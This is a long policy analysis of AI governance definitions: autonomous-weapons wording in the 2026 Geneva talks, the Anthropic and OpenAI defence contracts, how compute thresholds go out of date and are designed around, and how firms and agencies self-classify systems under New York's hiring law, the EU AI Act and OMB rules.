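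In another respect, the definition became narrower. The provisional wording of November 2024 covered systems that identify "and/or" select a target and then attack it. The adopted wording joins all three steps with "and", so a state can argue that a weapon falls outside the definition if a person carries out any one of them.

The definition therefore describes weapons that work without human intervention, and the report requires human control of them. The two can be consistent because a commander can control such a weapon beforehand by choosing where it flies, for how long and what it may attack. Türkiye stated for the record that the wording sets no new legal standard and does not require constant direct control (United Nations).

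Delegates weakened the text in stages. On 3 September the chair, Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, removed a paragraph on manufacturing and other issues. An earlier draft had told states to refrain from making or acquiring weapons that cannot comply with the law of armed conflict. He explained that "shall" sounded too much like a treaty for some delegations, while "should" might dilute existing duties. Because it is difficult to ensure that people understand a weapon, he also changed a clause to require only that they *can* understand it (United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026)). In Article 36's view, a control standard depends on what the operator actually knows, so this small edit weakened the clause considerably.

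The chair kept the paragraphs on the human role for an informal session that evening. Switzerland warned that further cuts could put the whole package at risk. The Washington Post reported that on the last day US and Russian diplomats had more safeguards deleted, including a requirement that people review targets chosen by AI (IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026)). *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款* (谭, 2026), a report for China's state news agency, adds from the same story that the deletions included requirements for predictable and reliable operation. The US and Russia each brought about ten lawyers to a closed meeting, and smaller delegations could not keep up with the edits.

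The Red Cross had called the predictability duties essential to meaningful human control. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) still judged the adopted text good enough to start negotiating a treaty.

### One verb in November

States met again in Geneva in mid-November for the convention's review conference, where a clear majority backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the wording changed. By Thursday evening, "consider and formulate" had appeared as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol". On Friday night the majority gave up "protocol". At about two on Saturday morning the text still proposed to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions".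 Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions", and by half past three both had been removed.

The states agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". The instrument's legal status is open, and either Russia or the United States can block any later step towards binding rules. In 2025, Article 36's *UK stays mute as France, Germany and 40 more states agree* had called it possible, "bordering on likely", that Russia, the United States or others would veto negotiations or insist on something other than a legal instrument.

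Løvold concludes that supporters will have to pursue a treaty elsewhere, where no single state has a veto. Such a treaty could contain a real definition of human control, but it would bind only the states that joined. The states likely to stay out include the two powers that spent 2026 removing safeguards, so the treaty would affect them mainly through political pressure. I think it would still be worth having, because journalists, courts and allies could judge those countries' weapons against a published definition.

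### Anthropic and the Defense Department

The department and Anthropic disagreed about who would interpret similar words in a contract. In July 2025 the department gave the company an agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms excluded using its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told officials to put "any lawful use" into AI contracts, and he later gave Anthropic until 27 February to accept.

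Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, refused. He described fully autonomous weapons as those that take people out of the loop entirely and automate the choice and attack of targets. He accepted that they might be critical to national defence, but argued that current models were not reliable enough to run them, and offered to help improve them. On surveillance, he argued that AI can assemble scattered, lawfully obtained data into a picture of anyone's life, and that the law had not caught up.

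The department answered that it had no plans to do either thing, that existing law and policy already covered both, and that a supplier should have no say in military operations. The last point has some force, because an officer can't plan around software whose maker might decide mid-mission that it is being used in breach of the terms of service. But someone also has to interpret "lawful", and under the department's wording that would have been its own lawyers. Directive 3000.09 requires a review of most fully autonomous weapons but doesn't ban them, so "any lawful use" would have included any that passed. Under Anthropic's terms, the company would have interpreted the wording first, because it could withhold its service, and the department would have had to argue or sue if it disagreed.

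President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth designated the company a "supply chain risk", a label meant for suppliers that might let an enemy sabotage military systems. Anthropic sued in two courts because the department had made the designation under two statutes. On 26 March Judge Rita Lin, in California, blocked the president's order and the designation under one statute, finding that the government had probably punished the company for its public criticism. On 8 April a federal appeals court in Washington declined to suspend the designation under the other statute while it heard the case. Both rulings concerned how the government may treat a supplier, and neither court needed to decide what "fully autonomous" means.

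OpenAI announced its own agreement on the day Anthropic's deadline expired. The agreement allows all lawful uses but bars OpenAI's system from independently directing autonomous weapons "where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". The department's main policy on these weapons requires appropriate human *judgment*, so a government lawyer could argue that no policy requires human *control*, in which case the clause would forbid very little.

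OpenAI pointed to other protections. It said the contract refers to the law and policy in force at signing, including the January 2023 directive, so a later, looser directive would not loosen the contract. This became important in June, when NSPM-11 ordered the directive rewritten. OpenAI also said it would run its models only in the cloud, which keeps them off the weapons, and that its own cleared staff would stay involved. Within days of signing, after public criticism, the parties added a ban on intentionally using the system for domestic surveillance of Americans. The word "intentionally" leaves room for argument about data that officials collect for another purpose.

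According to Small Wars Journal, NSPM-11 also requires contracts to stop vendors from disabling or degrading mission-critical systems without federal approval. A company could still write "no fully autonomous weapons" into its terms if the department agreed. But if it thought the military had broken those terms, it could no longer enforce its own interpretation by switching the system off.

### One target every five seconds

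A military unit might use software to search drone video for enemy vehicles. Every five seconds, or 720 times an hour, the software proposes a target to an operator, who sees a cropped picture, a confidence score and two buttons. If he approves, a drone attacks. If one in twenty proposed targets is really a civilian vehicle, and he rejects four of the 36 an hour, drones attack the other 32, each with a person's approval.

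In a second version, the software attacks unless the operator objects within five seconds. He sees the same screen and makes the same mistakes, and the same 32 vehicles burn.

| Phrase | Operator must approve | Operator may object |
|---|---|---|
| "Meaningful human control" (Article 36) | Not met: too little information and time | Not met, for the same reasons |
| "Appropriate levels of human judgment" (2023 directive) | Probably semi-autonomous, so no senior review | Autonomous, so senior review unless exempt or waived |
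| Geneva text, September 2026 | Probably outside the definition | Probably covered |
| Anthropic's exclusion | Probably permitted | Open to argument |
| OpenAI's contract | Probably permitted | Depends on whether policy requires "human control" |

Only the campaigners' phrase treats the two versions alike. The others depend largely on whether a person acts before the weapon fires, and a click counts as acting. The directive classes software that suggests targets as semi-autonomous if the operator keeps control over the decision to select them. A critic could say that this operator has not kept that control, but, as Sari (2026) notes, the directive defines an operator only as "[a] person who operates a platform or weapon system". It sets no minimum for what that person knows. Before the Geneva text was final, SIPRI, a Swedish peace research institute, pointed out that the text's definition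 would not cover AI systems that only help people choose targets.

The word "capable" in the Geneva text might still cover the first version. If the unit could turn off the approval step in the settings, the system would be capable of attacking without intervention, whatever the operator does today. A state would reply that a weapon should be judged by how its users have configured it, and the text does not settle the point.

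The deleted clause on human review would also have done little to protect the people in those vehicles, because the operator does review each target, though only for five seconds. The law of armed conflict still requires commanders to take feasible precautions, so the attacks could be unlawful whichever of these phrases is used. But investigators would examine that after the strikes, whereas rules on human control are meant to stop such a system from entering service.

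The drafters could fix much of this without prescribing a number of seconds by counting a person as intervening only if that person can usually tell a wrong target from a right one. An army could test this before deployment by inserting known civilian vehicles into the video and counting how many the operator rejects. The operator here rejects four of 36, so the software would count as choosing the targets. With two minutes and the full video for each proposal, he might reject 34, and the same system would then be under human control by a standard that an outside inspector could check.

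## How numerical thresholds go out of date and are designed around

A count of training operations gives regulators a number that an inspector could check, which the weapons talks lack, but that number goes out of date. The case for having legislatures set the threshold and the case for having agencies set it first differ on how quickly this happens. Legislators can set the threshold and leave it alone if 10^26 operations will mean much the same in five years, but someone needs the power to change it if that stops being true within a year.

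### Why drafters chose compute

*Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) gives several practical reasons why training compute suited regulators. Large training runs need scarce chips and a lot of energy, both of which officials can track. Researchers had also found "scaling laws", under which a model's errors in predicting text fall smoothly as its developer adds compute and data, so officials could roughly forecast a model's ability before it existed. Only a few rich companies could afford such runs, which kept the regulatory burden off everyone else.

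Compute is only a proxy for capability, and capability is only a proxy for risk. Better text prediction tends to bring better programming, for example, and a better programmer may be a better hacker. The amount of harm depends on who can use the model and what safeguards it has. A compute threshold works as long as compute tracks capability and capability tracks risk, but better training methods are weakening the link between compute and capability.

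### The arithmetic of decay

If the compute needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of *k* each year, a capability that takes 10^26 operations today will take 10^26 / *k*^*t* operations after *t* years. The threshold has to fall at the same rate to keep covering it.

In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026), Anson Ho estimated *k* at about 10, with an 80% chance that it lies between 2 and 50. Epoch AI is a research institute that tracks AI development, and most of the debate over thresholds relies on its estimates. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) gives a central estimate of 6.

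| Value of *k* | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 × 10^25 | 2.5 × 10^25 | 1.3 × 10^25 |
| 6 | 1.7 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 4.6 × 10^23 |
| 10 | 10^25 | 10^24 | 10^23 |
| 50 | 2 × 10^24 | 4 × 10^22 | 8 × 10^20 |

California's SB 53 became law in September 2025, and under its timetable a revised definition could take effect in January 2028. If the compute needed for a given capability halves each year, it will have fallen almost fivefold by then, which a legislature could accept. If it falls tenfold each year, it will have fallen about 180-fold, and the annual review will have achieved very little.

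Published estimates of algorithmic progress disagree partly because they measure different things. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a 2024 study that put the improvement at 2 to 6 times a year. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* tracks the least training compute yet needed to reach each level of ability, and gets its 60× figure by weighting some levels more heavily than others. This catch-up rate is arguably more relevant to a law about danger, because it measures how quickly the compute needed to build a dangerous model falls.

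There are good reasons to doubt the high figures, though. Ho points out that a *k* of 10 implies a million-fold gain in efficiency between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, which came out almost six years apart and do not seem to use very different algorithms. He suspects that better training data explains much of the gain. The estimates also rest on few models, and developers can tune a model to the benchmarks used to measure it.

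*k* is also unlikely to be constant. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compared an older design, the LSTM, with the transformer design behind today's language models. The transformer was 6.3 times more efficient at 10^15 operations and 26 times more efficient at 3 × 10^16. If improvements generally help large runs more than small ones, the compute needed for a given capability will fall more slowly as that amount shrinks, and the last column of the table overstates the decay. But the experiments stopped at 10^18 operations, a hundred-millionth of the American threshold, so applying this pattern to runs near the threshold is also an extrapolation.

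Meanwhile, Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, reports that the compute behind leading language models is growing fivefold a year. A threshold meant to single out the newest models would have to rise at that rate, while one meant to track a fixed level of danger would, on Ho's guess, have to fall tenfold a year. If the two started at the same level, they would differ by a factor of 50 after one year. Giving an agency the power to update a threshold therefore does little to solve the problem unless the law also says which purpose the threshold serves.

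### How many models have crossed

The first model trained with more than 10^25 operations was GPT-4, released in March 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models*. When EU negotiators settled on that threshold in December 2023, developers had announced about four such models. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) reports around 20 by the end of 2024, with none above 10^26. In mid-2025 Epoch AI listed 33 models above 10^25, plus 22 that it could not confidently rule out.

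The first model above 10^26 was xAI's Grok-3, in February 2025. Three months later, Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 10 notable models over that threshold by 2026, 30 by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. Its low and high scenarios for 2030 were 61 and 528. GovAI's *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecasts 103 to 306 models above the European threshold by the end of 2028.

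The known count is well below that projection. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites Epoch AI's data as showing only three models above 10^26 in May 2026 (Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5) and around fifteen between 10^25 and 10^26. Developers may have trained fewer large models than projected. OpenAI, for example, used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5 because it focused on further training of a smaller model, according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*. The count also probably misses some models, since many developers do not publish their compute totals.

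Outsiders' estimates are rough enough to change who appears to be covered. Epoch's mid-2025 list put GPT-4.5 at 6.4 × 10^25, below the American threshold, but the later count puts it above. When a developer discloses too little, Epoch estimates compute from benchmark scores, a method that is off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Regulators are not much better placed. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) found that neither the EU nor the United States had set up an independent technical way to check the totals developers report.

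### Staying under the line

A highly capable model can fall below a compute threshold for several reasons, most of them ordinary engineering choices. Few developers would distil a model mainly to avoid compliance work, but whatever their motive, a law that relies on the threshold does not cover the resulting model.

**Reusing another model.** Distillation can save a great deal of compute. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's abilities with about 3% of the compute. Pistillo and Villalobos propose that regulators allow for savings of up to about tenfold when counting the compute behind such models. The distiller, the hypothetical company that trained a small model on a larger one's outputs, used 2 × 10^25 operations. Multiplying by ten gives 2 × 10^26, which would exceed every American threshold set at 10^26. Some distilled models gain far less from their teachers, so this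 crude multiplier would work best as a rebuttable presumption.

New York took the opposite course and dropped distillation from its RAISE Act. CSIS suggests this was because a clause naming one technique would miss small, powerful models made with another.

A developer can also train a small model and then enlarge it instead of training a large one from scratch. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that this saves 20% to 76% of the compute, and they propose that regulators add the saved compute back to the model's total.

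**Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.** Suppose a developer trains a base model with 9 × 10^25 operations and then refines it with another 1.5 × 10^25. The total exceeds the 10^26 threshold in President Biden's order, but the order did not make clear whether the second stage counted. Pistillo and Villalobos would count fine-tuning once it exceeds 15% of the original compute, because in their data performance rose by a statistically significant amount, about 2%, at roughly that point. Their rule would cover this developer but miss one that used only 1.2 × 10^25 operations for fine-tuning, although that total is also above 10^26. Counting every stage, as SB 53 does, is simpler and leaves no such gap.

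A reasoning model uses extra compute when it answers, either by working through a problem at length or by trying it many times and picking the best attempt. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times the normal compute on answers lets a developer train with about 100 times less compute. On that basis, a model trained with 10^24 operations could match one trained with 10^26. *Beyond Training* (2026) notes that neither the EU's threshold nor Biden's order addresses this.

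Pistillo and Villalobos want regulators to count the compute a model uses to answer questions, which is harder than their other proposed fixes. A developer knows how much compute it spent on training, but users decide how long the model works on a question, and anyone who downloads an open model can run it for as long as they can pay. The people a safety law is meant to guard against can also most easily afford the extra compute, since someone designing a weapon needs a few good answers rather than millions of cheap ones. A regulator could at least rate each model at the longest working time its developer offers.

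Two companies might avoid a threshold of 10^26 operations by splitting the training of a model. One could train it with 6 × 10^25 operations and hand it to the other, which trains it further with the same amount. The finished model has used 1.2 × 10^26 operations, but neither company has reached 10^26 itself, so American laws that look at each developer's own compute might cover neither. Under the EU's guidelines, the second company would count as a provider because it added more than a third of the original compute, though Mayer Brown (2025), a law firm, notes that it would have to meet only the duties relevant to its changes. Legislators could close this gap by adding up the compute of companies that plan a model together, much as SB 53 already adds up the revenue of affiliates.

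The EU's guidelines allow two main methods for counting the operations used in training. One multiplies the number of chips by the seconds they ran, their peak speed and the share of that speed they actually reached. *Thomson* (2026), a paper on a family of language models, gives an example. In one stage, 16 chips ran for 10,674 seconds at 30% of a peak of 2.25 × 10^15 operations a second, for a total of 1.15 × 10^20 operations. The other method multiplies the model's parameters by the number of text fragments in its training data, then by six. A model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion fragments comes to 3.6 × 10^25 operations.

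Either result may be wrong by up to 30%, according to Mayer Brown, so a developer that reports 9.9 × 10^24 could have used about 1.3 × 10^25 and still have followed the guidelines. The choice of which compute to count can matter more. The EU counts compute spent on generating synthetic training data, according to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*. A submission in the Bundestag lobby register, where lobbyists file papers with the German parliament, proposes excluding it. Developers often use such data to transfer a strong model's skills to a weaker one, so excluding it would widen the gap that distillation already opens. Changes like this get little attention, even though the threshold for a general-purpose model rose tenfold, from 10^22 operations in the Commission's working paper on the guidelines to 10^23 in the final version, according to Orrick's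 *EU Commission* (2025).

### Weak models above the line

A fixed threshold also covers models that nobody needs to worry about. Epoch's list of models above 10^25 includes Inflection-2 from 2023 and the first Mistral Large from early 2024. Newer and much cheaper models have overtaken both. Under the EU's current rules, their developers would have had to evaluate them for systemic risk or persuade the Commission that there was none. As compute gets cheaper, more of the companies in this position will be small, and Ball warns that some of them might be unable to comply.

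Heavy spending does not guarantee a strong model. Grok 4 was pretrained on more data than any other model at the time, but reviewers did not judge it markedly better than smaller rivals such as GPT-5, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*. A company with inefficient methods can have heavier duties than a more efficient competitor whose model is just as dangerous.

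Companies that want less regulation cite these cases as a reason to raise the threshold, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports a recommendation to raise the EU's to 10^26, with periodic reviews. That would exempt the makers of weak models, but also the distiller, which the current threshold covers. No single threshold can exempt those makers and still cover the distiller, because models of very different ability now use the same amount of compute.

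### What happened to the supercomputer limits

Export controls offer two long trials of numerical thresholds, and in both of them officials already had the power to change the numbers.

In the 1990s, the United States set its supercomputer export limits in MTOPS, or millions of theoretical operations per second. From 1995, American companies needed a licence to sell computers above 7,000 MTOPS to civilian buyers in countries such as China and Russia. As ordinary computers caught up, the government raised the limit in 1999, twice in 2000 and again in 2001, and it reached 190,000 in January 2002.

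That is a 27-fold increase in about six years, or roughly 1.7 times a year. Officials struggled to keep up even though this rate was far below Ho's guess for AI and they only had to raise the limit, which pleased the industry. An agency that wanted a compute threshold to track a fixed level of danger would have to lower it repeatedly, against the wishes of the companies it newly covered.

Then the measure itself failed, because buyers could link many small, uncontrolled machines into a cluster that did the work of a supercomputer, and the rating of any one machine did not show this. Congress's auditors called the system ineffective in December 2000, but the Commerce Department did not replace MTOPS with a different formula until 2006.

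### What happened to the chip limits

Nvidia responded to the US chip controls of October 2022 by designing chips that fell below one of their thresholds. The Commerce Department had restricted sales to China of chips that reached a set level of processing power and could also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Nvidia's A100 was above the first limit and exactly at the second, so the rule covered it. Within about a month Nvidia was offering China the A800, which had the same processing power but exchanged data at 400 gigabytes a second. It later sold a similarly modified version of its stronger H100, called the H800. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported training its V3 model on 2,048 H800s.

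This was legal, and Nvidia did it openly. The department had joined the rule's criteria with "and", so slowing down one feature exempted the chip from the whole rule.

The department rewrote the rule in October 2023, a year after the original. It dropped the data-exchange test and relied on a chip's processing power and its processing power per unit of chip area. Nvidia responded with the H20, whose processing power score of 2,368 was just below a limit of 2,400. The H20 was far weaker than the H100 at training models, but its faster memory made it good at running them, which became more valuable once reasoning models arrived. In April 2025 the government required a licence for the H20 and for any chip with similar memory or data-exchange speeds, and by July it was promising to grant those licences.

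The case partly supports giving this power to agencies. The department fixed its mistake in a year without a vote in Congress, and it could change the measure as well as the number, which Bommasani and colleagues also recommend for AI thresholds. But Nvidia needed about a month to redesign its product, and the department took eleven more to respond. Officials used the same discretion to close the H20 gap in April and to reopen it in July, when nothing about the chip had changed.

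### Other things to measure

*Capability tests* measure something much closer to the danger than training compute, and they would apply equally to a distilled model and any other model with the same abilities. They would also cover models that catch up using little compute. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in October 2026 that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, were six to seven months behind closed ones in cyber capability. A fixed test of hacking ability would cover those models as they caught up, however little compute they used. But the results come only after training, the science is young, and a developer that knows the threshold score can train its model to stay below it.

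Regulators could therefore use compute to decide which models to test, and base developers' duties on the results. *Beyond Training* similarly treats compute as a useful first screen that cannot govern what happens after training. The compute threshold and the burden of testing would both have to be low. Epoch knew of at least 324 models above 10^23 operations in mid-2025, and it is feasible to give each a quick standard test but not a full risk assessment.

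*Revenue and spending tests* are easy to check against company accounts. They show which developers can afford compliance but are a poor guide to which are dangerous. Spending tests also go out of date as chips improve. Epoch AI finds that chips deliver 49% more performance per dollar each year. At that rate, the $100 million cost floor in California's vetoed SB 1047 would have bought twice as much compute every 1.7 years. A Michigan bill uses a better test. It would cover a model that cost more than $5 million in compute if its developer had also spent over $100 million on developing models in the past year, a total that includes the many experiments behind a cheap final run.

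Ball's answer is to regulate companies instead of models. He argues that the company will outlast "the model" as a legal concept because developers may one day train their models continuously. Duties on a company could also cover its internal models, research practices and security, none of which is tied to a particular number of training operations.

Legislators would still have to define which companies are covered. A test of revenue above $500 million would cover the distiller, which earns $900 million from other products, but also a supermarket chain that has never trained a model. Adding a requirement of $100 million in yearly spending on AI development would exclude the supermarket, and also the distiller if the $12 million spent on its small model was most of its AI budget. The hypothetical start-up, which spent $72 million training a model above 10^26 operations, would meet neither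 test. Company-based rules suit the few firms that train the largest models but do little about a newcomer with one good idea, so they work best alongside a capability test.

### Evidence that would decide between fixed and updated thresholds

Better measurements of *k* would help most. Researchers would need to train old and new designs at scales much closer to the legal thresholds and include the later stages of training, which existing estimates largely miss. If *k* turned out to be near 2 for dangerous abilities, a legislature could keep its threshold fairly useful by revising it every two or three years. If *k* were 10 or more, only a body that can act within months could keep the threshold useful.

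Regulators could also check whether compute is a good proxy for danger by running the same biological and cyber tests on several dozen models trained with between 10^23 and 10^27 operations, using the developers' confidential totals instead of outside estimates. If nearly all the models that scored above a set danger level were also above the compute threshold, compute would still be a useful proxy. If many were below it, changing the number faster would not be enough, and whoever updates it would also need the power to change what the law measures.

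## What happens when companies and agencies classify their own systems

An inspector can check how much compute a developer used. It is much harder to check whether software "substantially assists" a hiring decision or serves as "a principal basis" for refusing a benefit, because the answer depends on how staff use the software's output. Lawmakers usually leave that judgment to the company or agency that would have to comply. Supporters of self-classification argue that nobody else knows the system well enough. Critics expect companies and agencies to find reasons why the duty does not apply to them. New York City's hiring law, the EU's AI Act and the US government's rules for its own agencies offer some evidence of how self-classification works in practice.

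### New York's hiring law

Local Law 144 of 2021 bars employers in New York City from using an "automated employment decision tool" unless the tool has had a bias audit within the past year. Employers must also publish information about the audit and notify candidates. The city began enforcing the law on 5 July 2023, according to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's web page *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*.

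The council's definition was broad. According to Mondaq's *NYC issues final regulations on automated employment decision tools law*, it covers software built on machine learning, statistical modelling, data analytics or AI that produces a score, classification or recommendation, if the employer uses that output "to substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making". A score that counts for a third of a hiring decision substantially assists that decision in the ordinary sense of the words.

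In April 2023, the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection adopted a rule that gave the phrase a narrower meaning (*Notice of Adoption of Final Rule for Local Law 144*, 2023). Software now qualifies only if the employer relies solely on its output, gives the output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions drawn from other factors, including a person's judgment.

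Suppose the supermarket chain from earlier sections combines a software score with an interview and a written test. The law applies if the chain weights them 40, 30 and 30 per cent, but not if it weights them 33, 33 and 34, though the software still determines a third of each applicant's result. The department also widened the definition by dropping a condition in its earlier draft about how developers had refined the software. The final rule therefore covers more kinds of software but fewer ways of using it.

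An employer that decides it is outside the law does not have to tell anyone or record its reasons. *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster, Vecchione and colleagues, 2024) ran into this problem when 155 student investigators checked 391 employers for the documents that the law requires. The students found audit reports from 18 employers, under 5%, and notices to candidates from 13.

Those figures do not show that the other 373 employers broke the law. Some probably used no such software. Others may have given its output too little weight to fall under the rule, and some may have ignored a requirement to have it audited. In each case an outsider finds nothing posted, which the researchers called "null compliance".

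Nearly all the audits the researchers did find reported impact ratios above 0.8. An impact ratio divides the rate at which a tool selects one group by the rate for the group it selects most often, and American employment lawyers commonly treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign. The researchers suggested that employers' discretion might explain this result too. A firm that received a bad audit could stop using the tool, change its weights, or withhold the audit, so the published audits are probably not a fair sample.

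State auditors had better access. The New York State Comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, examined the department's enforcement between July 2023 and June 2025, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), a compliance guide, reports that the auditors reviewed 32 companies and found 17 instances of potential non-compliance, where the department had found one. The auditors called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised the department's complaint handling and the accuracy of its reviews (DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026)).

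The 17 instances are evidence against the most innocent explanation for the student survey's results, that almost no employer has anything to audit. But they are only potential breaches, and 32 companies are too few to estimate a citywide rate. According to DiNapoli's newsletter, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), the department had particular trouble spotting breaches when employers did not disclose their use of AI or post an audit. Applicants often don't know that software screened them, so they have no reason to complain. An employer that wrongly exempts itself and stays silent is therefore less likely to be caught than one that publishes a flawed audit.

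### The European exemption

The EU's AI Act requires more from a company that exempts itself. A system intended for one of the uses in Annex III, such as hiring or credit assessment, is normally high-risk. Article 6(3) exempts a system that poses no significant risk of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights, "including by not materially influencing the outcome of decision making". The amended text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) lists four conditions, any one of which is enough. Applied to hiring, they might cover the following software:

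- a *narrow procedural task*, such as converting every CV to the same layout;
- *improving the result of a completed human activity*, such as correcting the grammar of a rejection letter that a recruiter has written;
- *detecting patterns in past decisions*, such as flagging a recruiter whose recent choices depart from his usual practice, provided the software does not replace or influence the earlier assessment without proper human review;
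- a *preparatory task*, such as translating applications before a recruiter reads them.

The word "preparatory" could exempt many systems, because almost any software that leaves the last step to a person prepares for that step. Legislators limited the exemption by making a listed system always high-risk if it profiles people. The supermarket chain's software profiles applicants when it scores how well they are likely to do the job, so its vendor cannot claim the exemption even if recruiters read every file.

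Some software is harder to classify. Suppose a program reads the employment dates in each CV and sorts the files by years of experience. The vendor can describe this as clerical work that doesn't evaluate anyone. But if a recruiter with 400 files reads only the first 60, the sorting order determines which 340 applicants are rejected.

A provider can claim the exemption without official approval. It must document its reasoning before it sells the system, give the document to national authorities on request, and register the system in an EU database.

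In November 2025 the Commission proposed dropping the registration duty as part of its package of amendments. Providers would still have written their assessments but kept them in their own files. An authority can ask for a document only if it knows the system exists, so the proposal would have recreated much of New York's problem.

The Parliament passed the final text on 16 June 2026 and the Council adopted it on 29 June, according to Digital Policy Alert. The text kept the registration duty, which the European Parliament and Council described as "crucial for effective market surveillance and public accountability", but cut the amount of information providers have to enter. Most of a provider's work is in the assessment itself, which the Commission had not proposed to abolish, so dropping the register would have saved companies fairly little compared with what the public would have lost.

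The register will still miss some systems. It covers providers that accept that their product falls under Annex III and then claim the exemption, but not vendors that decide their product is not on the list.

The register could also give the Commission the evidence it needs to change the four conditions. The Commission may add or modify a condition only if it has "concrete and reliable evidence" that some listed systems pose no significant risk. It must delete a condition if such evidence shows that doing so is necessary to maintain protection. But the high-risk duties for listed uses do not start until December 2027, so nobody can yet count how many providers claim the exemption or which condition they rely on.

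The best available substitute is a study from before the Act was final. In 2023 appliedAI, a German organisation that helps companies adopt AI, published *Risk Classification of AI Systems from a Practical Perspective*, for which its staff examined 106 AI systems used in businesses. They judged 18% to be high-risk and 42% not to be, and could not decide about the other 40%. The true high-risk share of the sample could therefore be anywhere from 18% to 58%, whereas the Commission had expected 5% to 15% of AI systems to be high-risk. The sample was not random, and Article 6(3), which was added to the Act later, may have settled some of the doubtful cases and created others. Still, appliedAI's staff were not trying to escape any duty and could not classify 40% of the systems, so a company that misclassifies its own system is not necessarily acting in bad faith.

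### "High-impact" AI in American agencies

The US government has published far more data about its own systems. On 3 April 2025 the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office, issued the memo *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, which requires agencies to take extra care with "high-impact" AI. AI is high-impact when its output serves as "a principal basis" for decisions or actions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on such things as civil rights, health, or access to jobs and public services.

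Agencies must test such a system before deployment, assess its impact, monitor it, train its operators and make sure people can intervene. Where appropriate, they must also give the people affected a human review and a chance to appeal. An agency that had not done this within a year had to stop using the system. The rules do not cover national security systems, and the intelligence agencies are exempt from these duties.

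The memo lists 15 categories of use that OMB presumes to be high-impact, among them medical diagnosis, facial recognition by police, risk assessments of asylum seekers, fraud detection in public services and the screening of applicants for federal jobs. An agency can rebut this presumption by its own decision. An official writes down why the use does not meet the definition and notifies the agency's chief AI officer, who has to show the document to OMB only if OMB asks.

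The presumption is also weaker than it looks because it applies only when a listed use of AI "serves as a principal basis" for an agency's decision, so the agency still has to determine most of what it would without the presumption. An agency that thinks its software merely informs officials could argue that the presumption never applied. President Biden's budget office also used "principal basis" in its definition, but it presumed that a listed use was covered if the AI would "control or significantly influence" the outcome, which is a much easier test to meet.

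An agency that accepts the high-impact label can ask for a waiver from particular duties. The chief AI officer must grant the waiver personally, show that the duty would increase risk overall or unacceptably impede critical operations, report the waiver to OMB within 30 days and recertify it every year. Agencies must publish summaries of waivers and of decisions to rebut the presumption that a use is high-impact. Because a waiver takes more effort than deciding that the label does not apply, an official who wants to avoid the duties has a clear reason to reject the label. The available counts are consistent with that incentive. FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* counts 110 uses that agencies classed as presumed high-impact but determined not to be. FedScoop's earlier review of the compliance deadline, *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies.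 Not all were ready*, found hardly any waivers. One was at the Department of Energy, for a document search tool that the department did not classify as high-impact.

### What the inventories show

Agencies reported 3,611 uses of AI for 2025 and classified 445 of them, or 12.3%, as high-impact. In 2024, under the Biden administration's labels, the figures were 351 and 16.5%, according to Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026). AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, which rebuilt OMB's data file, shows that the rates vary widely between agencies.

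| Agency | Reported uses | High-impact | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veterans Affairs | 367 | 215 | 59% |
| Justice | 314 | 114 | 36% |
| Homeland Security | 238 | 55 | 23% |
| Energy | 340 | 29 | 9% |
| Health and Human Services | 447 | 2 | 0.4% |
| NASA | 425 | 1 | 0.2% |
| All agencies | 3,611 | 445 | 12% |

Part of the fall since 2024 comes from a change in NASA's reporting. NASA reported 425 uses, up from 18, mostly because it began to include research projects. Without NASA, the 2025 share would be about 14%, so its new entries account for roughly a third of the drop.

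Brookings also matched more than 1,000 individual uses across the two years by agency and name. Of those that agencies had flagged as risky in 2024, 175 kept an equivalent label in 2025 and 32 lost it, including nine that the Justice Department uses in law enforcement. In more than half of the downgrades, the agency justified the change by saying the AI was not the principal basis for a decision. Agencies added the label to eight other uses in 2025.

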